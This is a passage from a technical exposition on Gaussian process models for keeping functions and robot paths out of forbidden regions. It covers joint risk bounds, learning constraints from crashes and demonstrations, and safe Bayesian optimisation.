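With the table between heights 0.4 and 0.8 at x = 1, a complete cut leaves the mean at 0.61, inside the table, just as a penalty factor of e⁻³ did. After the cut, 50.4% of the probability lies above the table, with a mean of 1.37, and 49.6% lies below it, with a mean of −0.17. Either mean would be a usable path height. The most probable path needs a safety margin because it touches the table's edge.

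### Ten obstacles and 1,024 cases

A continuous function that avoids an obstacle must pass entirely above or entirely below it. With obstacles at separate inputs, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for 10 obstacles, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Obstacles stacked at the same input add fewer combinations. Three of them give four, one for each gap, instead of eight.

Each combination s is a set of ordinary bounds, Cₛ, and is therefore convex. The full posterior is a mixture of truncated GPs:

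p(f | data, no collision) = Σₛ wₛ p(f | data, Cₛ)

The weight wₛ is P(Cₛ | data) divided by the sum of these probabilities over all combinations. For 10 obstacles with one virtual point each, a computer could evaluate all 1,024 weights. Many would be negligible because a smooth path rarely switches sides between obstacles that are close together.

A wide obstacle needs several virtual points, and the algorithm must put them all on the same side of it. If it chose a side for each of five points independently, 30 of the 32 possible patterns would send the curve through the obstacle between points.

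Moving a sampler from one combination to another is difficult. Gibbs sampling, for example, redraws one value at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose two neighbouring points inside one obstacle have N(0, 1) distributions with correlation 0.99, and both values are at 1.5, above an excluded band from −1 to 1. To fall below −1, a redrawn value would have to land more than 17 standard deviations from its expected value given the other. In practice, the sampler would stay above the obstacle, and its output would not show that another route existed.

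Kochan and Yang note that standard samplers do worse on distributions with several peaks. They use a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that gives the simulated particle a random mass, which helps the sampler explore uneven distributions. However, they apply it to one-sided limits and monotonicity, not to bands.

*Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (Moss, Astfalck and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowGP, a more general sampler designed for any condition whose likelihood a program can evaluate. It turns random noise into a posterior draw in 1,000 small steps. In a test with seven observations and limits on the function's height and slope over a grid of 64 inputs, FlowGP matched or beat methods designed for such constraints.

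FlowGP replaces each inequality with a narrow probit factor, so its constraints are, strictly speaking, soft. Sharpening a condition does not always improve the result. In Moss and colleagues' test with ten nearly exact observations and a known true posterior, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.12 as the assumed noise shrank from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.63 at 10⁻⁶. FlowGP could accept an excluded band as a condition, but its strong guarantees cover only log-concave likelihoods, which include convex constraints but not excluded bands. For conditions outside this class, the proven error bound can grow exponentially. Moss and colleagues expect better performance in practice, but their main experiments do not include an excluded band.

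Jensen's construction would also partly extend to obstacles. For given wave coefficients, each obstacle rules out one interval of values for the intercept a₀, so 10 obstacles leave at most 11 permitted intervals. A program could sum the probabilities of these intervals exactly, and the curve would avoid each obstacle across its full width. But the density of the wave coefficients could then have many peaks, which would bring back the problem of moving between routes.

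### Choosing a side first

The practical remedy is to choose whether the function passes above or below each obstacle. Each excluded band then becomes an upper or lower bound, so all the methods for bounds apply and the posterior mean is safe wherever the bound holds.

Choosing a side for each obstacle separately can produce a combination that is far less probable than the best one. With no other obstacle, the path is almost equally likely to pass above or below the table at x = 1. Suppose a second obstacle at x = 1.5 fills every height below 1, so the path has to go over it. Passing above both obstacles is then nearly 400 times as probable as passing below the first and above the second, which would require a climb of at least 0.6 over a distance of 0.5. A planner should therefore compare P(Cₛ | data) for whole combinations, or at least for groups of nearby obstacles.

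For a designed path, choosing the wrong side leads to a detour, a climb too steep for the robot, or no feasible path. A planner can detect these problems before the robot moves and then try the other side.

When the function is measured, choosing the wrong side of an excluded band rules out its true values. Suppose a valve always settles either shut, at a position below −1, or open, at a position above 1, and the prior for its position is N(0, 1). A sensor with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 reads −1.5. If the model permits both sides, the posterior probability that the valve is shut is almost 1. But if an engineer has assumed that the valve is open and restricted the model to that side, the posterior mean is about 1.08.

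The error does show up in p(C | Y). For the assumption that the valve is open, the reading reduced this probability from 16% to about 4 in 10 million. An engineer who fixes a side should recompute the probability after every measurement and reconsider the other side when it drops sharply.

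## Checking a whole region instead of single points

The same tests can show how well leverage, penalties or truncation has kept a function out of a region. The simplest is to compute the fitted model's probability of the forbidden values at one input.

### The risk at one input

If the posterior at x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the forbidden values run from a to b, then

P(a < f(x) < b) = Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

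In the running example with f(0) = 1, if a table occupies heights 0.4 to 0.8 at x = 1, the probability that f(1) falls in that interval is 0.596 − 0.397, or about 20%. If the posterior is no longer normal, the share of sampled functions that land in the interval estimates this probability instead.

For a measured function, this test has to use the model without the constraint, since truncation makes the risk zero by construction.

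### Why small risks add up

Suppose a model gives the value at each of 50 inputs a 1% chance of breaking the limit. The chance that at least one value breaks it is 1% if they always do so together, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, if they are independent. It can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, 50%, which is known as the union bound. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which ten independent points that are each safe with probability 85% are all safe only 19.7% of the time.

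The union bound can be close to the actual probability of failure. In the reactor example, where f is the safety margin and one test at setting 0 measured 1, each setting between −0.56 and 0.56 has at least a 95% probability of being safe. But the probability that the whole interval is safe is only about 90%. A function that falls steeply to the right of 0 tends to rise on the left, so failures at the two ends almost never coincide and their probabilities add up. For the whole interval to be safe with 95% probability, it has to shrink to about ±0.48.

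Smoothness can also make the joint risk almost equal to the largest single one. Between settings 0 and 1 it is about 22%, the same as at setting 1 alone, because a function with a length scale of 1 rarely dips below zero and recovers within that distance. Between 0 and 3, no single setting has a risk above 50%, but the joint risk could be as high as 69%. (This limit adds the risk at the far end to the expected number of times the function crosses zero on its way up.)

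Geostatisticians have studied this problem as the estimation of excursion sets, the inputs where a function exceeds some level. *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) gives two examples in which the points that are each 95% likely to exceed the level are less than 95% likely to all exceed it. *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models* (2012) instead builds sets from the joint probability that all their points exceed the level, and a check with 50,000 samples confirmed that these sets had the intended coverage. If the excursion set is the safe set, everything outside such an estimate is a confidence region for the dangerous inputs, as *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (2016) points out.

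Pensoneault and colleagues trained a GP with a limit on the probability of breaking a bound at each point. Training can instead use a joint limit, which applies to the probability of breaking the bound anywhere in the region. *Infinite-dimensional spherical-radial decomposition for probabilistic functions* (2026) describes a GP whose hyperparameters were fitted this way with a lower bound. Only about 2% of the functions sampled from it broke the bound.

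### Sampling whole functions

The most widely applicable way to estimate the joint risk is to draw many functions from the posterior, evaluate each on a fine grid and count those that enter the region anywhere. Each function's grid values have to be drawn jointly, because drawing them separately would discard their correlations.

Sampling functions gives an estimate of the risk, not a guarantee. If none of 10,000 sampled functions enters the region, the true risk could still be about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million samples, none of which enters the region. A function can also enter the region between grid points, so the check can miss it. Cardelli and colleagues sampled 10,000 functions at 2,025 points around a test input, and describe the result as only an under-approximation of the risk.

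Getting at least one sampled function close to the true one everywhere can take many more draws. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) shows that the chance that every one of N samples differs from the true function by more than ε somewhere is less than (1 − e⁻⁽ᶜ⁺ᵠ⁾)ᴺ, where C is a constant and φ grows as ε shrinks. If C + φ is 10, it takes about 66,000 samples to bring this bound below 5%. Unlike most other guarantees, this one does not assume that the true function is a draw from the GP.

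### A grid with a safety margin

To cover the gaps in a grid, one can limit how far the function might move between neighbouring points. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every x in the region satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x) + γ, with β = 2 log(M/δ)

M is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the region. The first term comes from a union bound over the centres of the balls, and γ is a margin that covers the points between them. The size of γ depends on τ and on how quickly the true function, the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation can change. If the band around μ(x) never touches the forbidden values, the function avoids them throughout the region with probability at least 1 − δ.

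In one of their simulations, Lederer and colleagues chose τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 1% for a region of 10 by 8 units. Covering the region then takes nearly 10¹⁸ balls, but the grid exists only in the proof, so nobody has to evaluate the model at all of them. Their formulas give a √β of about 9.6, compared with 2.6 for a single point. With τ = 0.01 it would still be 6.0, so making the grid a million times finer adds fewer than four standard deviations.

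The grid must be fine because the margin is very pessimistic. For a squared-exponential kernel (η = ℓ = 1) with the simulation's 81 data points and noise level, γ is about 0.1 for τ = 10⁻⁸ but at least 60 for τ = 0.01. The proof also requires an upper bound on the slope of the true function. Lederer and colleagues show how to derive one from the kernel, but found it 10 to 100 times too large.

### Bounds on the highest value

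Probability theory offers another way to cover a continuous region. Let Z be a GP with mean zero, E the expected value of its highest point in the region, and s² its largest variance there. For any u above E, the Borell-TIS inequality gives

P(Z exceeds u somewhere) ≤ exp(−(u − E)² / 2s²)

The highest point therefore varies around its expected value, E, no more widely than a single normal variable with variance s², however many points the region contains. E is difficult to find, so Cardelli and colleagues bound it with Dudley's entropy integral. The integral depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the region, where the distance between two inputs is the standard deviation of the difference between their function values.

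Their Theorem 1 limits the probability that f falls by more than δ between a test input x* and any other input in a surrounding box. The limit is exp(−η²/2ξ), where ξ is the largest variance of f(x*) − f(x) in the box and

η = δ − (largest fall in the mean) − 12 ∫₀^(r/2) √(m ln(1 + √m K D/z)) dz

The box has m dimensions and sides of length D. The standard deviation of the difference between two function values in the box has a maximum of r, and K limits how fast it grows with the distance between the two points. The theorem applies only if η is positive.

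In the reactor example, overheating means that the safety margin falls by more than 1 from its measured value at setting 0. The theorem then gives very different results for boxes of different sizes:

| Settings covered | Limit from the theorem | Risk at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | below 10⁻³⁰ | far smaller still |
| 0 to 0.1 | 19% | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0 to 0.5 | none, since η is negative | 3% |

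The integral causes most of the slack. For the largest box, the integral is 3.9, while the safety margin is only 1. The theorem is therefore most useful for small neighbourhoods where the model is confident.

Cardelli and colleagues tested the theorem on a GP trained on 128 points from a noisy quadratic function of two inputs. They compared two boxes, each extending 0.1 in each direction from its center. One was centered on the origin, where the mean is nearly flat, and the other on (3, 3), where the mean is steep and the variance is high. The theorem's limit was higher for the box at (3, 3), and it exceeded the estimate from sampled functions by a larger margin there.

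They then applied the method to a GP that classified handwritten digits, where a grid over the pixels would be far too large to sample. For each of 14 small patches, they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.05 or 0.15 and bounded the probability that confidence in the correct digit would fall by more than δ. The larger change almost doubled the bound for some patches and hardly moved it for others. Splitting boxes to refine the bounds can take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

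Two formulas in the paper's supplement need correcting before use. The Borell-TIS inequality is missing the minus sign in its exponent. The supplement also gives 2ξ as the upper limit for r, but ξ is a variance, so the limit should be 2√ξ. For variances below 1, the printed limit is too small, which could make the calculated risk too low.

### How much the guarantee costs

In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared sampling with Borell-TIS. They modelled a two-output system from 100 noiseless observations and looked for a confidence multiplier β large enough that the whole function would stay within β standard deviations of the mean.

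One method drew 1,000 functions on a grid of 15,129 points, sorted their largest deviations and took the appropriate value from the list. The other method added √(2 log(1/Δ)) to the average largest deviation, where Δ is the allowed risk. The table also includes the multiplier from a plain union bound over the same grid, which follows from the normal distribution and is not in the paper.

| Allowed risk Δ | Sampling | Union bound | Borell-TIS |
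|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.26 | 4.54 | 5.48 |
| 10% | 4.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| 1% | 5.32 | 5.33 | 7.33 |
| 0.1% | 5.63 | 5.75 | 8.02 |

For a single point, an allowed risk of 10% would require a multiplier of only 2.15. With the same allowed risk for the whole grid, new sampled functions stayed within the sampling-based band 90.0% of the time, as intended, and within the Borell-TIS band essentially always. This extra caution reduced the share of truly safe states that the method could identify from 74.6% to 63.0%. Borell-TIS allows the largest deviation to vary like a standard normal variable, which has a standard deviation of 1, but the largest deviation here had a standard deviation of only 0.32.

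The union bound does surprisingly well on this grid, but it would keep growing if the grid became finer. In theory, the Borell-TIS guarantee covers the continuous region. But in the experiments, Oh and colleagues estimated the average largest deviation on the grid, where it can only be smaller than over the whole region, so the multipliers in the last column are strictly guaranteed only for the grid.

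### Verifying the mean

A robot that follows the posterior mean needs a different check, because only that curve matters. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) computes guaranteed bounds on the mean over a whole box of inputs. The method encloses each kernel term between two simple functions whose extremes are easy to find, adds up the results, and splits the box wherever the bounds are too loose. The bounds are valid at every stage, and further splitting brings them as close to the mean's true minimum and maximum as the user wants.

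The running example needs only one step. Suppose a table fills the heights from 0.1 to 0.3 between x = 0.6 and x = 1.4. The mean, exp(−x²/2), is a convex function of x²/2, so its tangent at the middle of the range of x²/2 never rises above it. The tangent's lowest value over this range is 0.336, which is above 0.3 and so proves that the path clears the table. Splitting the interval at x = 1 raises the lower bound to 0.363, closer to the true minimum of 0.375.

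For regression, Patanè and colleagues verify only the mean, so a measured function could enter the region even if the mean passes. Their classification method includes a formula that also works for excluded bands. Given bounds on the mean and variance over a box, it finds the highest risk at any single point. More uncertainty can raise or lower this risk. With a mean of 0 and a forbidden band from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk peaks at 16% when the standard deviation is 0.59. The method covers every point in the box, but its result is the risk at the worst single point, not the joint risk over the box.

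### A wrong model can pass

These calculations usually treat the hyperparameters as known and the true function as a draw from the GP. If either assumption is false, the joint risk can be badly wrong even when computed exactly, and more samples or a finer grid would not reveal the error. In the reactor example, a model with a length scale of 2 gives a 95% chance that every setting between −0.96 and 0.96 is safe. If the correct length scale is 1, the risk of overheating somewhere in that interval is about 40% instead of 5%.

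Oh and colleagues also tested a system that was not drawn from their GP. With a squared-exponential kernel, the true function's largest deviation was 3.28, below the multiplier of 4.11. With a rougher kernel, it was 4.30, just below the multiplier of 4.44. These results are encouraging, but they come from one random system, and only 10,000 of its 100 million grid points were checked, while the theorem requires all of them. A wrong kernel can do more damage when an algorithm uses the model to choose experiments.

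### What a test of avoidance should report

Checking a model's assumptions requires information from outside the model, so a convincing test also needs the true function, or at least new measurements of it. Reporting four results would make such tests comparable.

The joint violation rate is the share of whole functions or runs that enter the forbidden region anywhere. Pensoneault and colleagues instead report the percentage of 1,000 test points at which the posterior mean is negative. If 100 fitted curves are negative at 1% of the points on average, the joint violation rate could be 1%, if one curve is negative everywhere, or 100%, if every curve dips briefly below zero. A rate estimated from few runs is also uncertain, since ten successes in ten independent runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

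The distance to the unsafe region shows whether runs without violations stayed far from it or nearly entered it. An average can hide the closest approach, so a report should include the smallest distance in each run. Finding that distance for a robot's path requires checking the robot's full width both at and between stored positions.

A model can avoid unsafe regions simply by fitting the positive data poorly, and measuring that fit reveals when this happens. In Yang and colleagues' shoulder-angle test, the constraint would look like a clear improvement if judged by its violation rate alone, but it raised the test error.

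The test should also include obstacles not used in training or tuning. A planner that receives a map of each new scene should keep the penalty settings it used on earlier scenes. A method that learns from negative examples should be tested on new obstacles of the same kind and on unmarked parts of the old ones. Shrivastava's driving test of GP-ND shows only the ten roadblocks used in training.

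## Learning the unsafe region from failures and demonstrations

Most of the methods so far need someone to mark the forbidden region in advance. But an engineer often knows that some settings make a robot fall without knowing which ones, so the boundary has to be learned from data. Failed trials reveal it directly, although the robot has to fail to produce them. Safe demonstrations can also reveal it, because a demonstrator who knows about an obstacle goes around it.

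### Success and failure labels

A failed trial often produces no measurement. If a simulation does not converge or a chemist cannot make a compound, the only result is the label "failed". Such failures are common in engineering design. *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues, 2025) cites a wing design problem in which up to 60% of candidates failed and an airfoil problem in which up to 82% did.

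A GP classifier can learn from such labels. It puts a GP on a hidden function and passes the function's value through an S-shaped curve to get a probability of success. Fitting the model raises the hidden function around successes and lowers it around failures. Yes-or-no labels do not have normally distributed errors, so the posterior has no exact formula. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) approximates the posterior with a normal distribution by minimising the KL divergence between the two.

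A search for the best setting can multiply each candidate's expected benefit by its probability of success, or reject candidates whose probability of success is below a chosen minimum.

### Crash constraints

A label leaves out how close a successful trial came to failing. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, combine the label with a measured quantity g, such as motor current, which has to stay below a threshold c. (Low values are safe here, unlike in the reactor example.) A successful trial gives a noisy measurement y of g, and a failed trial gives only its label. The likelihoods are:

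- success: H(c − g) · N(y; g, σₙ²)
- failure: H(g − c)

H is 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A success therefore counts as an ordinary measurement that also rules out values of g above c. A failure rules out values of g below c and is equally compatible with all values above c, so it can be used without making up a value of g.

Suppose c = 1, the prior mean of g is zero and η = ℓ = 1. If a trial at x = 0 succeeds with g = 0.9, the risk of failure at x = 0.5 is 33%. If it succeeds with g = −1, the risk is 0.003%. A classifier would get the same label in both cases. If instead the only trial is a failure at x = 1, the chance of success at x = 2 drops from 84% to 54%.

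Each trial adds a one-sided bound, so the exact posterior is a truncated normal with a single peak. Marco and colleagues approximate it with expectation propagation. The approximation gives g a mean μ and standard deviation σ at every setting, and the probability of success is Φ((c − μ)/σ). As with probit virtual points, the approximation puts back some of the probability that truncation removed, so in the last example the model still predicts a 12% chance of success at the setting that failed.

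The threshold c can also be unknown, in which case the model fits it as a hyperparameter along with those of the kernel. The prior on c covers only values above the highest g in any successful trial, because a trial succeeds only if g is below c. But failures yield no measurements, so how far c lies above that value can't be measured directly. In three simulated benchmarks, the average estimate was slightly above the true threshold, which is the unsafe direction. Marco and colleagues attribute this to the prior.

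They tested the model on Solo, a four-legged robot, trying to make it jump as high as possible. High jumps need a lot of current, but too much current makes the voltage drop, which shuts down the motors and crashes the robot. The team defined g as the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors and used the search to adjust four controller settings over 50 jumps. Ten of the failures clustered in one corner of the search space, and the best setting was close to them.

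Over ten repeats, the best setting gave an average height of 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m after manual tuning in earlier work. The paper's 34% improvement is calculated from heights above the robot's resting position, which is 0.25 m above the ground. These jumps drew about 104.5 A, and the model's estimate of the current threshold was 112.3 A. Marco and colleagues suggest storing this estimate for later safety mechanisms. Every measured current was below it, so an engineer who stores it should subtract a margin.

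### Invented bad values

A common shortcut is to enter each failure as a fixed bad score. Stenger and colleagues call this a simple heuristic. In the running example, f is performance, higher values are better, and f(0) = 1 is a measured score. The table shows the effect of entering a crash at x = 1 as a score of −3.

| Setting x | Predicted score without the crash | Predicted score with the crash as −3 |
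|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −2.86 |

The invented score makes x = 0.5 look very bad, although it may be a good setting. It also raises the prediction at x = −1 to almost twice the best score so far, because a smooth curve that falls steeply from 1 to −3 tends to be higher than 1 before the drop. The search might therefore go there next for no good reason. A separate model of crashes avoids both errors because it leaves the predictions of f unchanged.

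Marco and colleagues compared their method with three versions of the shortcut on test functions where half the search space was unsafe. The table shows the share of safe trials, averaged over 100 runs of 100 trials each.

| Method | 10 inputs | 6 inputs | 2 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bad scores (three versions) | 50–53% | 64–65% | 69–70% |
| Crash-constraint model | 78% | 69% | 79% |
| Ordinary constraint model, given c and the true g after each failure | 93% | 48% | 75% |

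Random testing would be safe 50% of the time, so the invented scores gave almost no protection with ten inputs. The crash-constraint model also found better settings than all three versions on every function. With six inputs, however, its safety advantage was small, and the ordinary constraint model was safe less often than random testing would be, despite its extra information.

Bussemaker and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 18 design problems, repeating each search 16 times. The changes below are relative to a search that ignores failed designs. Regret is the distance from the best known design, summed over the whole search, so a larger reduction is better.

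| Treatment of failed designs | Change in regret | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the worst value among the successes | −9% | −61% |
| Enter the mean of the five nearest successes | −35% | −23% |
| Enter a pessimistic GP prediction | −33% | −48% |
| Predict failures with a GP | −38% | −62% |
| Predict failures with a random forest | −44% | −61% |

Recording failures as the worst value prevented about as many of them as predicting them with a GP, but it led the search to much poorer designs. Hickman and colleagues say this is likely because the penalty also worsens the model's predictions for good settings nearby, which matters most when the best setting is next to the unsafe region. The random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, did at least as well as the GP, so the gain comes from modelling failures separately and does not depend on using a GP to do it.

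Ignoring failures can be even worse. In Hickman and colleagues' four tests with continuous settings, a search that ignored failures kept repeating the same failing experiment, and 63% to 94% of its trials failed. Entering the worst value for failures is not always worse than the alternatives, however. In a search for stable solar-cell materials, this method tested 4.2% of the candidates before finding a suitable one, compared with 3.9% for the best alternative, a difference within the margin of error.

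A failure can also enter the model as a comparison. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) covers searches in which a person only says which of two trials went better. It records each crash as worse than every successful trial, which lowers the model's predictions around the crash without requiring a numerical score for it. For walking robots, some researchers score a failed trial by a real measurement, the distance the robot covered before it fell.

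All these methods learn by failing, and avoiding failure too strictly can hurt the search. When Bussemaker and colleagues raised the minimum probability of success, failures became rarer but regret rose. They recommend a minimum of only 25%, which is reasonable for a simulation that might crash but unacceptable for a reactor.

### How a detour reveals an obstacle

In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) infer the unsafe region without any examples of failure. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a known objective, such as path length, while satisfying known constraints and avoiding obstacles unknown to the learner. Any detour that the objective and known constraints cannot explain must then be due to one of these obstacles.

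Suppose a demonstrator tries to minimize the sum of the squared step lengths and chooses a path through (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The sum is 4. Moving the middle point down to (0, 0) would reduce it to 2, and even a small move down would reduce it somewhat. If no known limit prevents this, there must be an obstacle just below (0, 1). The path therefore reveals a point on the obstacle's boundary and the direction in which the obstacle lies.

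The method does the same for every point on a demonstrated path, in three steps:

1. Check whether the known cost and limits alone could make the path locally optimal at this point. The check uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe how the cost and the active constraints balance at an optimum. If they cannot balance, the point lies on an unknown boundary.
2. Find the direction of the missing push. This gives the gradient of the unknown constraint function g, apart from its length. Discard the point if other directions would also fit.
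3. Fit a GP to g with the value zero and the estimated gradient at each remaining point. Positive g means unsafe.

The known limits matter because a car that cannot turn sharply may follow a curved path even with no obstacle in the way. In one test, the method correctly found that a curved path touched no obstacle. But it can miss contact, for example where a path runs along a flat wall and would have been straight anyway.

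The gradients are essential because a GP with a zero prior mean, trained only on zeros, predicts zero everywhere. With a gradient of 1 at a boundary point and η = ℓ = 1, the mean at depth s inside the obstacle is s·exp(−s²/2). At depth 1, the probability that the point is unsafe is 88%. At depth 3 it is only 51%, and at distance 3 outside the obstacle it is 49%. The learned obstacle therefore tends to have a hollow interior, and the model's predictions do not show whether places far from the demonstrations are safe.

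Both effects appear in the results. Chou and colleagues compared the GP with a method that builds obstacles from boxes and with a neural network trained on the same boundary data. Each table cell gives the percentage of states wrongly classified as safe, followed by the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe.

| Obstacle | GP mean | GP mean + 2.33σ | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
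| Wall of a cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 4.7 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| High ground, for a car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.04 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes, for a quadrotor | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.14 / 87.2 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree, for a quadrotor | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Obstacle for a robot arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.003 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The GP was far more accurate on complicated shapes. The box method did best only when the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the researchers had specified this. The neural network was a weak competitor because it had five large layers and only about a hundred boundary points to learn from.

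Many of the states that the GP mean misclassified as safe were inside obstacles, where no demonstration could go. A path would have to cross an obstacle's boundary to reach these states, so the errors are less dangerous than they look. Adding 2.33 standard deviations to the mean nearly eliminated the errors, but for the car it also wrongly marked 66% of the states as unsafe. Chou and colleagues argue that this caution can be useful because it keeps plans close to the demonstrations.

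Their planner requires at least a 90% joint probability that all stored points on a path are safe. The five car plans and six quadrotor plans they show all avoided the true obstacles, but eleven safe plans are weak support for the 90% figure.

The main weakness is that the method assumes demonstrators are optimal. If a demonstrator swings wide out of caution or habit, the method infers an obstacle that isn't there or overestimates the size of a real one. These errors are usually on the safe side. An obstacle that no demonstrator came near is a more serious problem, because the data contain no evidence of it.

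### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can reduce such gaps by asking for demonstrations in the right places. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this by choosing where each new demonstration starts and ends. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the GP to the existing demonstrations and draw several sample functions from it. Each sample is one guess at the obstacle's shape.
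2. On the boundary of each guess, find the point where the GP is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should brush against the boundary near that point. If the obstacle bulges outward there, they should be on either side of the bulge. If it curves inward, they should lie along the line that crosses the boundary at a right angle. The algorithm cannot know which case applies, so it tries both.
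4. Ask for the demonstrations, extract the new boundary points and refit the GP.

The start and goal should be safe. The algorithm requires them to be safe under the sampled guess and to have a minimum probability of safety under the full GP, but that minimum is only 55%, or 30% for some points. The printed formula for this condition lacks a minus sign, so it gives the probability that a point is unsafe. Anyone using the method with a real vehicle should correct the sign and raise the minimum.

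Qiu and colleagues compared their method with randomly chosen starts and goals. The table gives the percentage of sampled points that each method misclassified.

| Simulated system | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, three obstacles | 0.04, 0, 0.44 | 2.12, 0.88, 5.08 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81 | 5.77 |
| Point mass in a plane, four obstacles | 0.48, 0.40, 0.44, 2.38 | 1.00, 1.32, 3.48, 3.08 |
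| Point mass in space | 0.86 | 2.76 |

The active method did better in every test. Its advantage was smallest for the last planar obstacle, a rectangle, whose sharp corners are hard for a smooth GP to fit. The percentages combine both types of error, although only classifying an unsafe point as safe causes collisions. The simulated demonstrators solved the assumed optimisation problem numerically, so the tests do not show how well the method works when people take imperfect routes.

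### A constraint that hides danger

Failures and demonstrations give a model information about where the unsafe region is. A constraint can instead remove that region from the model. Suppose a GP predicts that a safety measure q at the next setting follows N(0.2, 0.5²), and that q below 0 is unsafe. The risk is Φ(−0.2/0.5), or 34%. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), a study of alloy design, uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how likely a design is to meet a requirement.

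An engineer who reasons that q must not be negative might now force the model to satisfy q ≥ 0:

| | Without the constraint | With q ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of q | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of q | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Stated risk | 34% | 0% |
| Real risk, if the original prediction was sound | 34% | 34% |

The constraint makes the setting look safer on average and the model look more certain. It can also reverse the decision about whether to run a test. If a safe test has a value of +1 and an unsafe one has a value of −10, the test's expected value is −2.8 under the original model and +1 under the constrained one.

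This also damages predictions at other settings. Suppose a neighbouring setting has the same prediction, N(0.2, 0.5²), and a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Forcing q ≥ 0 at the first setting lowers the predicted risk at its neighbour from 34% to 14%, although nobody has tested either setting.

As in the reactor example, it is a mistake to treat a requirement as a fact. A constraint on q is legitimate only if physics or other evidence rules out negative true values. A noisy sensor can still report a slightly negative density.

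A trial can supply this evidence. Marco and colleagues' model restricts g to safe values only at settings where the robot has succeeded. Chou and colleagues penalise their GP during training if it rates a demonstrated state as unsafe. This penalty is justified if the demonstrator passed through that state unharmed.

Knowing a limit also doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within it. Marco and colleagues note that an expert could estimate the robot's maximum current from the manufacturer's motor data. That estimate would be a good reason to fix the threshold c, but the model should still be able to predict currents above it.

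*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends excluding settings that violate known hard limits, such as unsafe temperatures, before the search begins, and modelling unknown constraints with probabilities. An unsafe temperature can be excluded in advance if it is set on the oven, but not if it results from the reaction.

If an independent cut-off would prevent 99% of the cases in which q would otherwise fall below zero, the risk in the example is 0.34%. The engineer should then include the cut-off and its failure rate in the model instead of imposing q ≥ 0.

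## Safe Bayesian optimisation: testing only points believed safe

Avoiding danger when measuring a function such as the reactor's safety margin means choosing carefully which settings to test. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input by fitting a GP to the results so far and using it to pick the next test. Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts each test to inputs that are safe with high probability under the model.

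Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2015. In SafeOpt, safety meant that performance never fell below a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated safety from performance. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), maximises one function f while keeping one or more safety functions g above a threshold.

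### SafeOpt step by step

The search needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. Without it, a GP with a prior mean of zero gives every setting a 50% chance of falling below a threshold of zero, so the model could never justify a first test. Engineers can often find a safe but poor starting point from a simulation or from experience. After that, each round has five steps:

1. For every candidate setting and every function, compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ. Take the confidence multiplier β as given here. (Some papers write it as √β.)
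2. Form the safe set, which contains every setting whose lower bound on each safety function reaches the threshold.
3. Find the maximisers, the safe settings that might be the best. A setting qualifies if its upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. Find the expanders, the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set. For each setting, pretend that a test there measured the upper bound on safety, update the model and check whether any new setting becomes safe.
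5. Among the maximisers and expanders, test the setting with the widest interval between its bounds on any function.

When the search ends, it recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

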